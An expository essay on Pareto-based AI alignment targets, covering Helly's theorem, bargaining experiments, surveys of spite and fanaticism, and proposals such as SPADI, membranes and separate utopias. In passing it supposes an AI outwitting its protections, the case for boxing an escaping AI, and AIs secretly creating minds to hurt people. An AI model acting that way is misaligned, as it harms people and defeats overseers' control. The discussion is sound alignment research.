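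*The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) states Helly's theorem: if every d + 1 members of a finite family of convex sets in d dimensions have a point in common, then the whole family does. So if each party's acceptable plans form a convex set in d dimensions and no plan suits everybody, there is a group of at most d + 1 parties for which no plan suits all of them.

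If the only question is how high the river should be, each party accepts a range of levels, and two people whose ranges don't overlap are enough to prove a conflict. With two dimensions, it may take three people, any two of whom could agree without the third. With ten dimensions, eleven people are enough, even in a population of eight billion. With a septillion dimensions, the limit is larger than the population, so the theorem no longer guarantees that a small group is enough to prove a conflict. Some conflicts might then disappear no matter which one person dropped out.

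The limit is higher when choices have to be whole numbers, as in yes-or-no decisions. *Helly's Theorem* (2015) gives a limit of 2ᵈ when this is true of every dimension. For example, a town deciding whether to build each of three projects has eight possible combinations. If eight residents each veto a different one, no combination passes, but any seven of them could agree on the one the eighth vetoed. If k dimensions have to be whole numbers and the other d can vary smoothly, the limit is (d + 1) × 2ᵏ. With ten smooth dimensions and three yes-or-no decisions, it is 88.

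A short proof of this kind would be useful to anyone supervising the AI. *Helly systems and certificates in optimization* (2021) builds on the same idea to define certificates, which are proofs that an answer to an optimisation problem is correct, and to measure their size. If an AI reported that no plan could pass, its operators could ask which people were in conflict and check only their demands. The theorem guarantees that such a group exists but doesn't identify it, and even if two people are enough, there are about 3 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs.

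### Finding a passing option

An option that passes everyone's constraints may exist and still be too hard to find. Cederborg distinguished this problem from his own claim, which was that no Pareto improvement exists. If one person demands what another refuses, he wrote, a clever AI can only confirm that no option passes. Computing power therefore matters only if a passing option exists.

Checking a plan that somebody has already proposed takes relatively little computation. The AI has to work out once whether each party would accept it, so twice as many parties means twice as much work. Checking only a sample of the parties would take even less, but it could easily miss eight refusers among eight billion people.

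Searching for a plan takes more work. One method is to start at the baseline, ask every party which direction she prefers, take a small step that benefits them all, and repeat until no such step remains. Sampaio studied how many steps methods like this need in the worst case. He measured progress by the length of the shortest weighted average of the parties' directions, which is zero when no small step benefits everyone. If the objectives are smooth but have no helpful curvature, halving this length can take about four times as many steps. The number of steps doesn't have to grow with the number of parties, but each step requires an answer from all of them.

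Some faster methods are unsuitable for a Pareto rule. For objectives with the right curvature, Sampaio gets close to the best possible speed by fixing a weight for each objective and optimising the weighted total. This reaches a Pareto-optimal point, but one party may fall below the baseline on the way, which is the same mistake the planner made in wanting to build the dam in the valley.

It can also be hard to tell whether a better plan exists. *Declarative Logic-based Pareto-Optimal Agent Decision Making* (Deb, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) considers agents, such as self-driving cars, that have several objectives and follow rules about what they may, must and must not do. One rule might forbid a car from entering a lane where another car is about to be. A set of actions is Pareto-optimal only if no alternative is better, so an agent has to rule out every alternative to confirm it. Deb and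 colleagues proved that this check is co-NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their algorithms still worked well in a realistic driving scenario, and they found faster ones for special types of objective. Randall guessed that working out what a parliament of delegates would decide is similarly hard.

Communication has a cost too. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studied N agents, both humans and AIs, who exchange messages about M objectives. They begin with different beliefs and continue until, with high probability, any two of them estimate the value of each objective to within a margin ε. Nayebi proved that in the worst case they need to exchange at least on the order of

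M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, however intelligent they are. For eight billion people, one objective and a margin of 0.01, this comes to roughly 4 × 10²⁰ bits, leaving out a constant factor. Each person's share would be about 7 gigabytes, or roughly the size of a film. A trillion objectives would make it a trillion times larger.

Nayebi also gives a method that reaches agreement with high probability, but his upper limit on the number of messages is enormous. It is on the order of

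M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε² × δ²)

where D is the number of possible states of the world for each objective and δ is the accepted chance of failure. If δ is also 0.01, the second term alone comes to about 2 × 10⁷⁷ messages for a single objective. The true requirement could be anywhere between the two bounds. Doubling the number of people multiplies the lower bound by 4 and the second term of the upper bound by 128.

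The minimum also grows in proportion to D for one broad class of methods, in which each bit can shift beliefs only by a limited factor. A world described by 80 yes-or-no facts has more than 10²⁴ possible states, so the variety that gives the AI more options can also greatly increase the number of bits needed to reach agreement.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and recommends agreeing on a short list of objectives. A designer who followed this advice would have to leave out some people's objections, whereas the Pareto test is supposed to count every objection.

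His bounds don't carry over directly to the Pareto test, because he uses "agreement" to mean that people's estimates are close. Everyone could agree to within a hundredth of a point that a dam would leave Mei worse off, and she would still veto it. People can also accept a plan without agreeing about what it will do. In Critch's cake example, Alice and her partner both preferred the bet because they expected the robot to see different colours. They would have had no reason to bet if they had first talked until their forecasts matched.

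## What surveys, experiments and history show about unanimous agreement

A Pareto baseline fails if even a few people would refuse every plan, and Cederborg and Randall could only guess how common such people are. Randall looked for survey evidence and found that over 16 per cent of people agree that they "would like to make some people suffer" even if it meant going to hell with them. Over 20 per cent would take a punch to make sure that someone they disliked received two. He concluded that such attitudes make it very likely, though not certain, that no plan would be acceptable to everyone.

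### How many people want others to suffer

Randall's first figure matches one in *What is malevolence?*, an essay on traits such as sadism and spite. That figure comes from an analysis of more than 37,000 people's answers. The essay also draws on surveys at DarkFactor.org, a website about these "dark traits". About 3 per cent of respondents gave sets of answers that, according to the essay, would be concerning in someone with significant influence over a transformative AI. People who seek out such a website may differ from everyone else, and the essay warns that dark traits are difficult to measure reliably.

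Verasight's *About a third of Americans would take a punch to land two* (2023) reports a survey on a political version of the punch question. Of 2,000 people, 35 per cent said they would take a punch if an official they disliked from the opposing party would receive two. Another 31 per cent disagreed, and the rest took neither side. Some of those who agreed may simply have been showing support for their own party.

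The survey closest to Bob's view of heretics asked about hell. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the dangers of movements that combine absolute certainty with hatred of outsiders, reports answers from 1,084 people in six countries. The researchers counted people as supporters of eternal punishment only if they agreed that we should create hell to punish evil people if it didn't exist, chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

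Random clicking can't explain these results. "Forever" was one of eleven choices, so a person who clicked at random would choose it about 9 per cent of the time and would still need to give the other two answers. However, someone who always clicked the last choice would always choose "forever", because it came last. The researchers started with 2,980 participants and removed those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or contradicted themselves. The share of supporters was much the same with or without the attention checks.

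If 11 per cent of all people held this view, that would be 880 million people. Six countries don't represent the world, and online surveys on such abstract questions are unreliable. But under a rule that gives everyone a veto, the true number would still matter even if it were many millions of times smaller.

### From a ticked box to an absolute refusal

Most of these people are probably not like Bob, who even after reflection would turn down anything an AI could offer him if it meant letting Dave go free.

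Gregg and Jeff could both gain from new cakes as long as r × s was no more than 1, where r and s are the points each man loses when the other gains one. The punch question gives a minimum for each rate. Someone who would take one punch to land two is willing to lose one point to cost another person two, so his rate is at least a half. If both men's rates were exactly a half, r × s would be a quarter, and they could easily share the cakes. But the rates could be higher. If each man would also take two punches to land one, r × s would be at least 4, and no gift of cakes could please both.

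The question about going to hell together has no such limit. Anyone who agrees and means it literally would accept hell in order to hurt someone, so nobody could bribe them. A sixth of the population seems unlikely to mean it literally, and ticking the box has no consequences.

Someone can also want a hell to exist and still accept an AI that doesn't create one. The three answers in the six-country survey show what people think should exist, but not whether they would prefer no AI at all to a rich and peaceful world in which the wicked went unpunished.

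Evidence is mixed on whether sadistic people would, on reflection, want to stay sadistic. *What is malevolence?* cites Sharpe and colleagues (2023), who asked people how likeable they found various dark traits. People high in these traits disliked them less than others did, but on average still rated them below the midpoint of the scale. Such a person might be glad to lose her wish to hurt others. Other people accept their cruelty as part of who they are, and psychiatrists include this kind of sadism in the definition of malignant narcissism. Experiments also suggest that sadistic people care whether their victims really suffer, so a convincing imitation of suffering might not satisfy them if they knew it was fake.

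*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics may still endorse their values after idealized reflection. It also says that many fanatics can reform, and that followers of fanatical movements are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, while some are only conforming or seeking an advantage. Idealized reflection would therefore probably change most of the 880 million. But each person's chance of remaining an absolute refuser would have to be less than one in 1.3 billion for there to be an even chance that none of them did.

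People's actions are better evidence than their survey answers. The essay mentions kamikaze pilots and suicide bombers, who gave up their lives for a cause, so at least some people will turn down almost anything an opponent could offer them. But a bomber who expects to go to paradise believes he will gain by dying, and an extrapolated version of him who learned that there was no paradise might accept the opponent's offer.

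### Why people who could be satisfied may still refuse

Even if nobody is like Bob and every plan's losers would accept compensation, unanimity can fail, because people can use a veto to get more than they need. In the valley, the dam gave Ines six points and Karl four, but Mei lost one. If the residents could transfer points to one another, Ines could give Mei two, and all three would be better off. But if the others can't check Mei's loss, she has a strong incentive to claim that it would be five points, so that they offer her more.

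In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagined someone choosing a voting rule without knowing which side she would be on in future disputes. A rule that requires unanimity protects her from decisions that harm her, but it also gives every member a reason to hold out for concessions, and the haggling takes up everyone's time and effort. They concluded that she might reasonably choose a rule that requires less than unanimity.

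People also gain by exaggerating their alternatives. *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2018) analyses a bargaining game in which talks can break down after a failed vote. Under unanimity, a player's expected payoff always increases with what she would receive after a breakdown. If the other players had to rely on her word for that amount, she would gain by overstating it.

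Mei takes a risk when she exaggerates, because the other two may give up on the dam. In a large population, this risk almost disappears. Suppose a reservoir would give half the residents of a region five points each and take one point from each of the others, and nobody can tell which half a neighbour belongs to. Under a simple scheme, everyone who admits to gaining would give one point to someone who reports a loss. Those who gain would have four points left and the others would have zero, so nobody would be worse off.

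But a resident who gains and pretends to lose will receive a point instead of paying one. She ends up with six points instead of four if the reservoir still goes ahead. To take away her reason to lie, the organizers have to make the reservoir less likely whenever another person reports a loss. Six points with a two-thirds chance are worth the same as four points for certain, so each report has to reduce the chance by at least a third. The honest reports of the people who really do lose have the same effect:

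| Residents | Honest reports of a loss | Highest possible chance of a reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 44% |
| 10 | 5 | 13% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 40 | 20 | 0.03% |

The reservoir would bring the same benefit per person in every row. It fails in the larger groups only because the organizers must accept a risk of cancellation to get honest answers.

More sophisticated payment schemes can't solve the problem in general. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome, meaning one with the largest possible total gains. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studied yes-or-no decisions that need everybody's agreement. It proved that, under very mild further conditions, if each person's gain or loss is known only to that person and is independent of everyone else's, the probability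 of an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of people grows. This happens even in one example where everybody knows that saying yes is efficient.

In a large population, one person's answer has almost no effect on whether a project goes ahead. So everyone can ask for as much compensation as the person who loses most would need, and the project can't pay them all.

### Would reading preferences directly help?

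An AI that could work out everyone's preferences without asking would not face this problem, because it would know that Mei would lose one point from the dam, whatever she said. Even partial knowledge would help if people's losses were related. For example, if everyone on Mei's street would lose about the same amount, the AI could detect her exaggeration by comparing her answer with her neighbours'.

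The theorem therefore has little bearing on a Pareto test that works perfectly on extrapolated preferences. It matters more for the version davidad described, in which stakeholders submit their own models and specifications and can exaggerate what they need. Governments would also have to agree to build the AI before it could infer anyone's preferences, and they could hold out for concessions at that stage.

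Perfect mind-reading would stop people from pretending to be hard to please, but the decision rule would still reward those who really are, like the fanatic in Randall's cake example. A movement that foresaw this could teach its children to be resentful, although extrapolation might remove the resentment.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg tested Buchanan and Tullock's argument with 48 students at Oxford. Groups of three had £20 to divide. In each round, every member proposed a division, all three voted on every proposal, and a computer picked one proposal at random. If that proposal had enough votes, it took effect; otherwise the pot shrank by 10 per cent and another round began. Half the students played under majority rule and the other half under unanimity. They played fifteen games in changing groups and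 received the money from one of them.

Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, repeated the experiment with 101 students. This time, groups of three divided £20, groups of seven divided £50, and the pot halved whenever a proposal failed. The two experiments had the following results:

| Experiment and group | Proposals passed in the first round: majority | Proposals passed in the first round: unanimity |
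|---|---|---|
| First experiment, groups of 3 | 87% | 70% |
| Second experiment, groups of 3 | 88% | 74% |
| Second experiment, groups of 7 | 75% | 67% |

The unanimity rule protected the students in the way a Pareto rule is supposed to protect people. In the last ten games of the first experiment, more than three-quarters of the proposals under majority rule gave one member nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each member at least 30 per cent.

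But agreement failed more often under unanimity, partly because some students in the first experiment became tougher when they had a veto. Students who were offered roughly 30 per cent of the pot, about what they could expect if they waited for the next round, refused it 64 per cent of the time under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule. Under majority rule, a student who blocks a deal risks being left out of the next one, which a veto prevents.

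Students who held out for a better offer gained little on average. Miller and Vanberg could follow 22 cases in which a student refused an offer under unanimity and another offer followed. The average offer rose from 28 to 32 per cent of the pot, but the pot had shrunk from £20 to £18, so the offer's value rose only from £5.60 to £5.76.

The second experiment gave less support to the idea that a veto makes people stubborn. Miller and Vanberg had expected unanimity to be more harmful in larger groups, but the difference between the two rules was 14 percentage points in groups of three and 8 in groups of seven. Once they controlled for each student's offer, neither the voting rule nor group size made students significantly more likely to vote no. Students in the larger groups were more willing to accept a bad deal. Under unanimity, they voted for 75 per cent of offers below an equal share, compared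 with 57 per cent in groups of three.

The larger groups failed more often mainly because six other people had to agree instead of two. The students making the proposals were also greedier in the larger groups. Under unanimity, they asked for 1.07 times an equal share in groups of three and 1.28 times in groups of seven.

The students in these experiments haggled over money, and any division that gave everyone some was better for all of them than no agreement. The experiments therefore didn't test incompatible demands. Even so, between a quarter and a third of proposals under unanimity failed, but a failure only delayed the group and shrank the pot, because its members could try again.

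### Statements drafted by an AI mediator

Some deals fail because nobody thinks of the right proposal, and an AI might be better than a student at finding one. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a study of the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that drafts joint statements for small groups who disagree about a political question. Each member writes an opinion. The system drafts several statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and combines the rankings to choose one. The members then criticize the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

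More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and group members often moved closer to a shared view after the discussion. Newer language models could presumably write better drafts.

A well-drafted statement doesn't necessarily satisfy everyone. The system chose the statement that did best in the combined rankings, and no member could veto it. Endorsing a statement also commits people to very little. Someone who accepts a carefully worded paragraph on immigration might still oppose a law based on it. And no mediator could write a plan that both Bob and Dave would accept, because they disagree about what should happen to Dave, not about how to describe it.

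### A parliament in which one member could stop everything

The best-known real example of a strict veto is the *liberum veto* in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth. Any one of its roughly two hundred deputies could end a session by objecting, which also voided all the laws the session had already passed.

The Sejm had required unanimity long before this became a serious problem. Deputies usually persuaded or wore down the few who objected. In 1652, the chamber accepted that one deputy, Władysław Siciński, could prevent it from extending its session, and later deputies followed his example. Between 1573 and 1763, the Sejm met about 150 times, and roughly a third of its sessions passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. The failures became more common over time, and only one session passed laws during the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763.

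Powerful nobles and neighbouring states learned that they could block a reform in the Polish Sejm by bribing one deputy, so a veto did not always reflect a deputy's own views. An AI that worked from people's real preferences would ignore a bribed objection, so in this respect the Sejm's record makes unanimity look worse than it would be under a Pareto rule.

In another respect, the record makes unanimity look better than it would under a Pareto test. A deputy who slightly disliked a law could let it pass to keep the peace, and for decades most deputies did. Under a Pareto test, a person can give way like this only if her preferences already include a wish to be accommodating that outweighs her dislike of the plan.

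Polish deputies could also get around the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn league that decided by majority. The Sejm that abolished the veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791 met as a confederation, so no single deputy could stop it.

### From seven people to eight billion

The passing rate under unanimity fell from 74 to 67 per cent when groups grew from three to seven. If every four extra people reduced it by the same proportion, it would be about 7 per cent for a group of a hundred and practically zero for a thousand. But the students in larger groups also became more willing to accept bad offers, and if this continued, the rate would fall more slowly. Two group sizes are not enough to tell which effect would be larger. Even if 99.9999 per cent of people accepted a plan, 8,000 people out of eight billion would refuse it, and researchers could not distinguish that acceptance rate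 from 100 per cent in a laboratory.

Surveys have a similar limit. Suppose researchers could reliably recognize an absolute refuser and found none among 1,084 randomly chosen people. They could then be 95 per cent confident that refusers made up less than about 3 in 1,084 of the population, which would still allow for 22 million worldwide. With a sample of 37,000, the upper bound would be about 650,000. If there were only one refuser on Earth, researchers would have to question 95 per cent of humanity to have a 95 per cent chance of finding that person.

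Evidence from small groups can show that unanimity is difficult, but not that billions of people would achieve it. It is also much better evidence about bargaining than about Cederborg's claim. An AI that knew everyone's preferences could remove most of the causes of failure in these examples, such as private information, bribery and poor proposals. Incompatible demands would remain, and an experiment with £20 and a group of students doesn't test for them, because none of the students objects to the people running it.

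## Limiting which preferences can block an option

Many demands are incompatible because people care about how others live. Designers could keep each person's veto but base it on only some of her preferences. Economists and philosophers proposed such limits long before anyone applied them to AI.

### Two readers and one book

In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen proved that the Pareto principle can conflict with even a small amount of personal liberty. Under this principle, one option is better than another if everybody prefers it. Sen's example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Prude wants nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants to read it, but he would rather Prude had to.

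| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it | 2nd | 1st |
| Lewd reads it | 3rd | 2nd |
| Nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd |

Liberty here means that each man decides about his own reading. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude decides, so nobody should read it. If the choice is between Lewd and nobody, Lewd decides, so Lewd should read it. But both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it. The ranking is circular, so whichever option society chooses, another one is better. Sen proved that if a rule follows the Pareto principle and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of options each, some sets of preferences will produce such a circle.

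The same preferences cause problems for a Pareto baseline. If the baseline is that nobody reads the book, Prude vetoes both alternatives, including the one in which Lewd reads it in private. If the baseline is that each man decides for himself, Lewd reads the book, and the only Pareto improvement is to take it away from him and have Prude, who dislikes it, read it instead. Preferences about other people's private affairs, often called "nosy" preferences, can therefore block a harmless option or allow an intrusive one.

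The philosopher Allan Gibbard argued that people can trade their rights away, so Lewd could give up the book in return for Prude's promise to read it. Sen objected that somebody would have to check that Prude was reading it, which would itself be intrusive. He preferred to weaken the Pareto principle. If Prude respects Lewd's right to choose his own books, Prude may not want his own nosy preference to count, even though he still has it. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people's rights settle some features of the world, and society ranks only the options that remain.

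Sen's solution depends on self-restraint, which Bob doesn't have when it comes to Dave, so the designers of an AI would have to impose it on him.

### Antisocial and external preferences

The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, wanted society to maximise the satisfaction of people's preferences, but he excluded antisocial ones such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that our duties to other people rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. In his view, a hostile person still belongs to the moral community, and his other preferences still count.

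The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what someone gets herself, from external preferences, about what others get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wishes, each swimmer benefits from her own preference and from somebody else's. Dworkin considered this a form of double counting, so he objected to counting external preferences, whether kind or cruel.

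Harsanyi's limit might not remove Bob's veto, because Bob sees himself as just, not malicious. Dworkin's limit would remove Bob's wish to see Dave punished, but it would also remove a mother's wish to protect her baby. Removing a preference matters more under a veto than in a sum, where it changes the total only slightly. Under Dworkin's limit, Arbital's vegan could no longer block a plan that was terrible for animals, and if animals aren't parties themselves, nobody could block it on their behalf.

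Dworkin argued for individual rights partly because he doubted that ordinary politics could separate personal preferences from external ones. An AI that worked out people's preferences directly might do better. But the designers of a Pareto rule would have to write down which preferences it ignores, which economists like Cederborg's Erik have never had to do. The definition would also need to cover preferences that nobody had ever imagined.

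### Removing the wish that others be worse off

Randall suggested removing "utility inverting" preferences, in which one person's score falls because another's rises. In the earlier cake example, Gregg and Jeff each lost two points for every new cake the other got, so no gift of cakes could please both. Randall's filter would set both losses to zero, and both men would then accept any gift.

People could still object to what others do. Dave's neighbour could veto a plan because she hates the sound of Dave cracking his knuckles, but not because the plan makes Dave happy. Randall expected Cederborg to ask about a version of Gregg who enjoys seeing heretics burn but doesn't care whether they suffer. The AI could show this Gregg a convincing illusion.

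Cederborg agreed that wishes about one's own experiences were not the problem. But Bob wants the fate of the world not to depend on an unethical AI. He doesn't want to see Dave suffer, or even want Dave to be unhappy for its own sake, so the filter leaves his preference untouched. Cederborg also describes George, another fanatic, who wants the AI to put every heretic in whatever situation George himself would most regret being in. George doesn't care how the heretics feel about it, and an illusion wouldn't satisfy him because he wants them to really be in that situation.

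Randall suggested applying the filter either to the Pareto test or to the delegates themselves. If it applied to the Pareto test, Bob's objection would still rule out every option. Randall named the version that filters the delegates Coherent Extrapolation of Equanimous Volition. Cederborg thought it would keep PCEV's flaw of rewarding people who want to hurt others. George could gain influence without strong feelings, because a delegate only has to mildly prefer an outcome that others dread. This assumes that the delegates bargain without davidad's restriction on the dictator, which would let the heretics veto George's plan.

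The filter may also remove too much. Suppose a woman objects to a plan that would free the man who attacked her. Her objection counts if she is afraid of him, but not if she wants him to suffer for what he did. Many victims would feel both, and the AI would have to decide how much of the objection came from each.

### Intef and Ahmose

To show that hostility wasn't necessary, Cederborg invented Intef and Ahmose, who follow different versions of ancient Egyptian religion. Builders used the stones of a ruined Middle Kingdom temple for a New Kingdom temple, which was later destroyed too. Intef believes that anyone with enough power has a duty to rebuild the older temple from the original stones. Ahmose believes the same about the newer one.

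Neither man wishes anybody harm. Either demand would be easy to meet on its own, and almost nobody else would mind. But each man thinks an AI that neglects its duty is unethical and would rather have no such AI in charge. The AI can use the stones for only one of the temples, so every option fails. A filter that ignored all preferences about human beings wouldn't help.

Cederborg then imagined an AI with a much stricter filter, called AI47, that also ignores preferences about itself, dangerous preferences, preferences that come from hatred or spite, and demands that are unreasonable or hard to meet. In the baseline, AI47 never acts, and somebody eventually releases a misaligned AI that kills everyone and destroys the stones. Intef and Ahmose would both count this as an accident, like an earthquake, and each would rather lose the stones by accident than have them go into the wrong temple or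 lie unused. AI47 can't arrange an accident, because anything it did to the stones would be deliberate.

The preferences that remain might look like this:

| | Intef | Ahmose | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Baseline: stones lost by accident* | 0 | 0 | |
| AI47 rebuilds the older temple | 10 | −30 | no (Ahmose) |
| AI47 rebuilds the newer temple | −30 | 10 | no (Intef) |
| AI47 leaves the stones alone | −20 | −20 | no (both) |
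| AI47 tosses a coin between the temples | −10 | −10 | no (both) |

The coin toss would pass if the test used expected scores and each man scored the wrong temple at −10 instead of −30. Cederborg's argument therefore holds only if each man dislikes the wrong temple more than he values the right one, or refuses to gamble at all.

AI47 also makes it too easy to argue that the list is empty. If it really ignores all preferences about human beings, it ignores Intef's wish to stay alive. If that wish counted, then for the argument to work, he would have to prefer everyone's death, including his own, to the wrong use of some stones. Cederborg accepts that very few people would let everyone die over this, but one such person on each side is enough to empty the list.

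Designers could keep adding to the filter, and each addition would remove some conflicts. But the Pareto test was supposed to protect people from a majority that found their concerns unimportant, and a designer who ignores Intef because his concern seems trivial treats him as that majority would.

### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg would rather change who controls a preference than decide which preferences are bad. An AI design has what he calls Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence (SPADI) if each person has meaningful influence over which preferences the AI adopts about her.

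In the book example, Lewd could keep the AI from adopting Prude's wish about what Lewd reads, and Prude could block Lewd's wish about what Prude reads. The AI would then consider only Prude's wish not to read the book himself and Lewd's wish to read it. Lewd reading the book would satisfy both wishes.

SPADI would also change PCEV. If each person had enough influence to stop the AI from adopting a wish to hurt her, a fanatic's delegate would have nothing to threaten the others with. SPADI would thus have the same effect as davidad's restriction, but without requiring an option that everyone on Earth accepts.

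Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that SPADI is incompatible with what he calls a Group AI, an AI that does what a group wants. In his proof, Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to keep liking it, while everyone else wants the AI to change him. They all feel equally strongly, nobody has any view about autonomy or obeying the group, and the change would have no side effects. A Group AI would change Dave, but an AI with SPADI would leave him alone.

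He gives his main reason for considering SPADI necessary in *A necessary membrane formalism feature*, a post about protecting an ordinary person called Steve:

1. If a very clever AI wants to hurt Steve, it will find ways around his protections that no human designer could foresee.
2. Closing every loophole that people can find is therefore not enough, and the AI must not want to hurt Steve in the first place.
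3. If Steve has no influence over which preferences about him the AI adopts, his protections can't stop it from adopting a wish to hurt him.

The first two steps resemble the argument against locking up an AI that wants to escape. The third is weaker than Cederborg suggests. He concludes that without SPADI, Steve has no reason to expect the AI to want to help rather than hurt him. But most people wish strangers mildly well, and designers could also forbid the AI from adopting hostile wishes about anyone. Steve would then have some protection even without a say. Cederborg can reply that such a ban would not cover George's instruction, whereas Steve could refuse even if the designers had not thought of George.

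Cederborg doesn't claim that SPADI is sufficient. If Steve cares deeply about a historical monument, the AI might treat the monument in a way that makes him wish the AI had never existed, even if it doesn't want to hurt him. To show how little a necessary condition can guarantee, Cederborg imagines a person, Gregg, who wants the AI to hurt most of humanity as much as possible. Gregg would reject any acceptable AI, but he would also reject an AI that hurt everyone.

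The definition also leaves a lot open. Cederborg admits that it will often be unclear whether a design has SPADI. He thinks the requirement is still useful because designers can reject any design that clearly lacks it. Anyone who wanted to build an AI with SPADI would have to settle at least the following points:

- **How much influence is meaningful.** A veto for each person would stop the fanatics. One vote among eight billion would not.
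- **Which preferences refer to a person.** Bob's demand that the AI punish Dave clearly refers to Dave. His aversion to an unethical AI doesn't name anybody, but it blocks the same options.
- **What happens when a preference refers to several people.** A wish that Ines get more land is also a wish that Karl get less. If everyone could veto any preference about her own share, nobody would have to accept less than she wanted.

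Cederborg suggests applying the idea to the trillions of constraints in davidad's rule by giving Steve a say over those that refer only to him. Dave could then remove the demand that the AI punish him. But the temple demands don't refer to any person, so nobody would have a say over them, and Intef and Ahmose would still leave the list empty. The two men would be much less of a problem in PCEV, because neither wants anything terrible to happen to others and so neither would gain extra bargaining power.

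### Boundaries around persons

Critch has proposed a different way to protect people, based on boundaries, or membranes. He defines a boundary as "the approximate causal separation of regions" in physical or abstract space (quoted in Lakin (2024), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*). His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a computer network's firewall. The post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* suggests defining safety largely as keeping such boundaries intact. A bacterium dies if its membrane breaks, and a human mind stays sound only if it can resist manipulation. Critch wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, so that an AI could respect people without first working out everything they want.

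Under a boundary rule, Bob could not object to an AI that let Dave go free, because Dave's freedom crosses none of Bob's boundaries. Boundaries are also prohibitions, so unlike Bob's demand, they can't rule out every option.

However, somebody has to decide how much "approximate" allows. A neighbour's music crosses the fence, and smoke from a distant factory enters everyone's lungs. If every such crossing counted, almost nothing useful would be permitted.

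Cederborg objects in *A necessary membrane formalism feature* that an AI could hurt Steve without crossing his boundary. Cederborg imagines a boundary so strong that the AI never affects anything Steve does or experiences and never obtains information from inside it. The AI could still create minds that Steve would care about, hurt them, and not tell him. It could design them without looking inside the boundary, because someone who knew Steve before the AI was built could describe what he cared about.

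Designers could extend Steve's boundary to cover everything he cares about, but other people may care about the same things. Two people's boundaries would then overlap at the historical monument, and they might demand opposite treatments of it, which is the same problem that Pareto vetoes have. Cederborg would extend the boundary only to the moment when the AI adopts preferences about Steve, as SPADI does. Each person can then influence preferences about herself without any two people needing control over the same part of the world.

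According to Cederborg, Critch has also suggested that boundaries might provide a fallback for negotiations, one that billions of people could be regarded as having agreed to without communicating. Cederborg thinks incompatible demands for punishment would make this fallback fail, just as they make the Pareto baseline fail.

### A separate world for each person

If boundaries work better when people's territories don't overlap, an AI could give each person her own territory. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) describes a separate utopia for every human. An AI advocate would build each person's world according to her extrapolated wishes. A few rules would apply everywhere, such as bans on unwanted torture and on using one's world as a weapon.

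This would settle many disputes. Prude could live in a world without the book while Lewd read it in his. Roko pointed out that most human conflicts are between people who live close to each other, and that most people care more about their own surroundings than about the whole universe. But Intef and Ahmose could not both have the original stones, and Bob would still know that Dave was going unpunished somewhere.

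Cederborg responded with a case in which Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone but does want an ethical AI to have built his world. By Bob's standards, such an AI has a duty to punish Steve, a heretic. Bob's advocate therefore creates OldSteve, the person Steve would have become in other circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. Nobody tortures him, but his own mind makes him suffer terribly. Steve would regard OldSteve as a version of himself and would be horrified, but he never finds out.

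Roko thought Bob's advocate shouldn't be able to know that Steve exists. Cederborg took this to mean deleting a large part of people's memories, which would make it much harder to define what they would want after extrapolation. Roko also recognised that Bob's advocate might still create someone who resembled Steve.

Roko admitted that he had no fully satisfactory way to stop people from interfering in one another's worlds. He suggested letting anyone stop a computation in someone else's world by giving up an equal amount of their own resources, after which both amounts would be destroyed. This loss was meant to encourage negotiation, but Cederborg objected that it would not deter people with modest needs.

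Suppose everyone has 100 units of resources and ten people agree to wipe out nine others. To do it, they must destroy 900 of their own 1,000 units, which leaves them with 10 each. If that is enough for a long and pleasant life, they have given up nothing they care about. In the same way, a majority of 55 per cent could destroy everything the other 45 per cent owned and still have a tenth of all the resources left. Separate worlds give people fewer reasons to interfere with each other, but the remaining disputes still need a rule.

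### Leaving out people who can never be satisfied

A simpler repair would be to leave out anyone whose demands rule out every option. Removing Bob would allow plans that leave Dave alone. But removing Dave would also let the AI meet the remaining demands, by making everyone else rich and punishing him. The designers can only choose between Bob and Dave by judging what each of them wants, and it is hard to see how they would choose between Intef and Ahmose.

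Cederborg mainly warns against excluding only the people nobody could satisfy. He expects that people much like Bob, but whom concessions could just barely satisfy, would then dominate the outcome. They would mostly want a say over how other people live, not more wealth.

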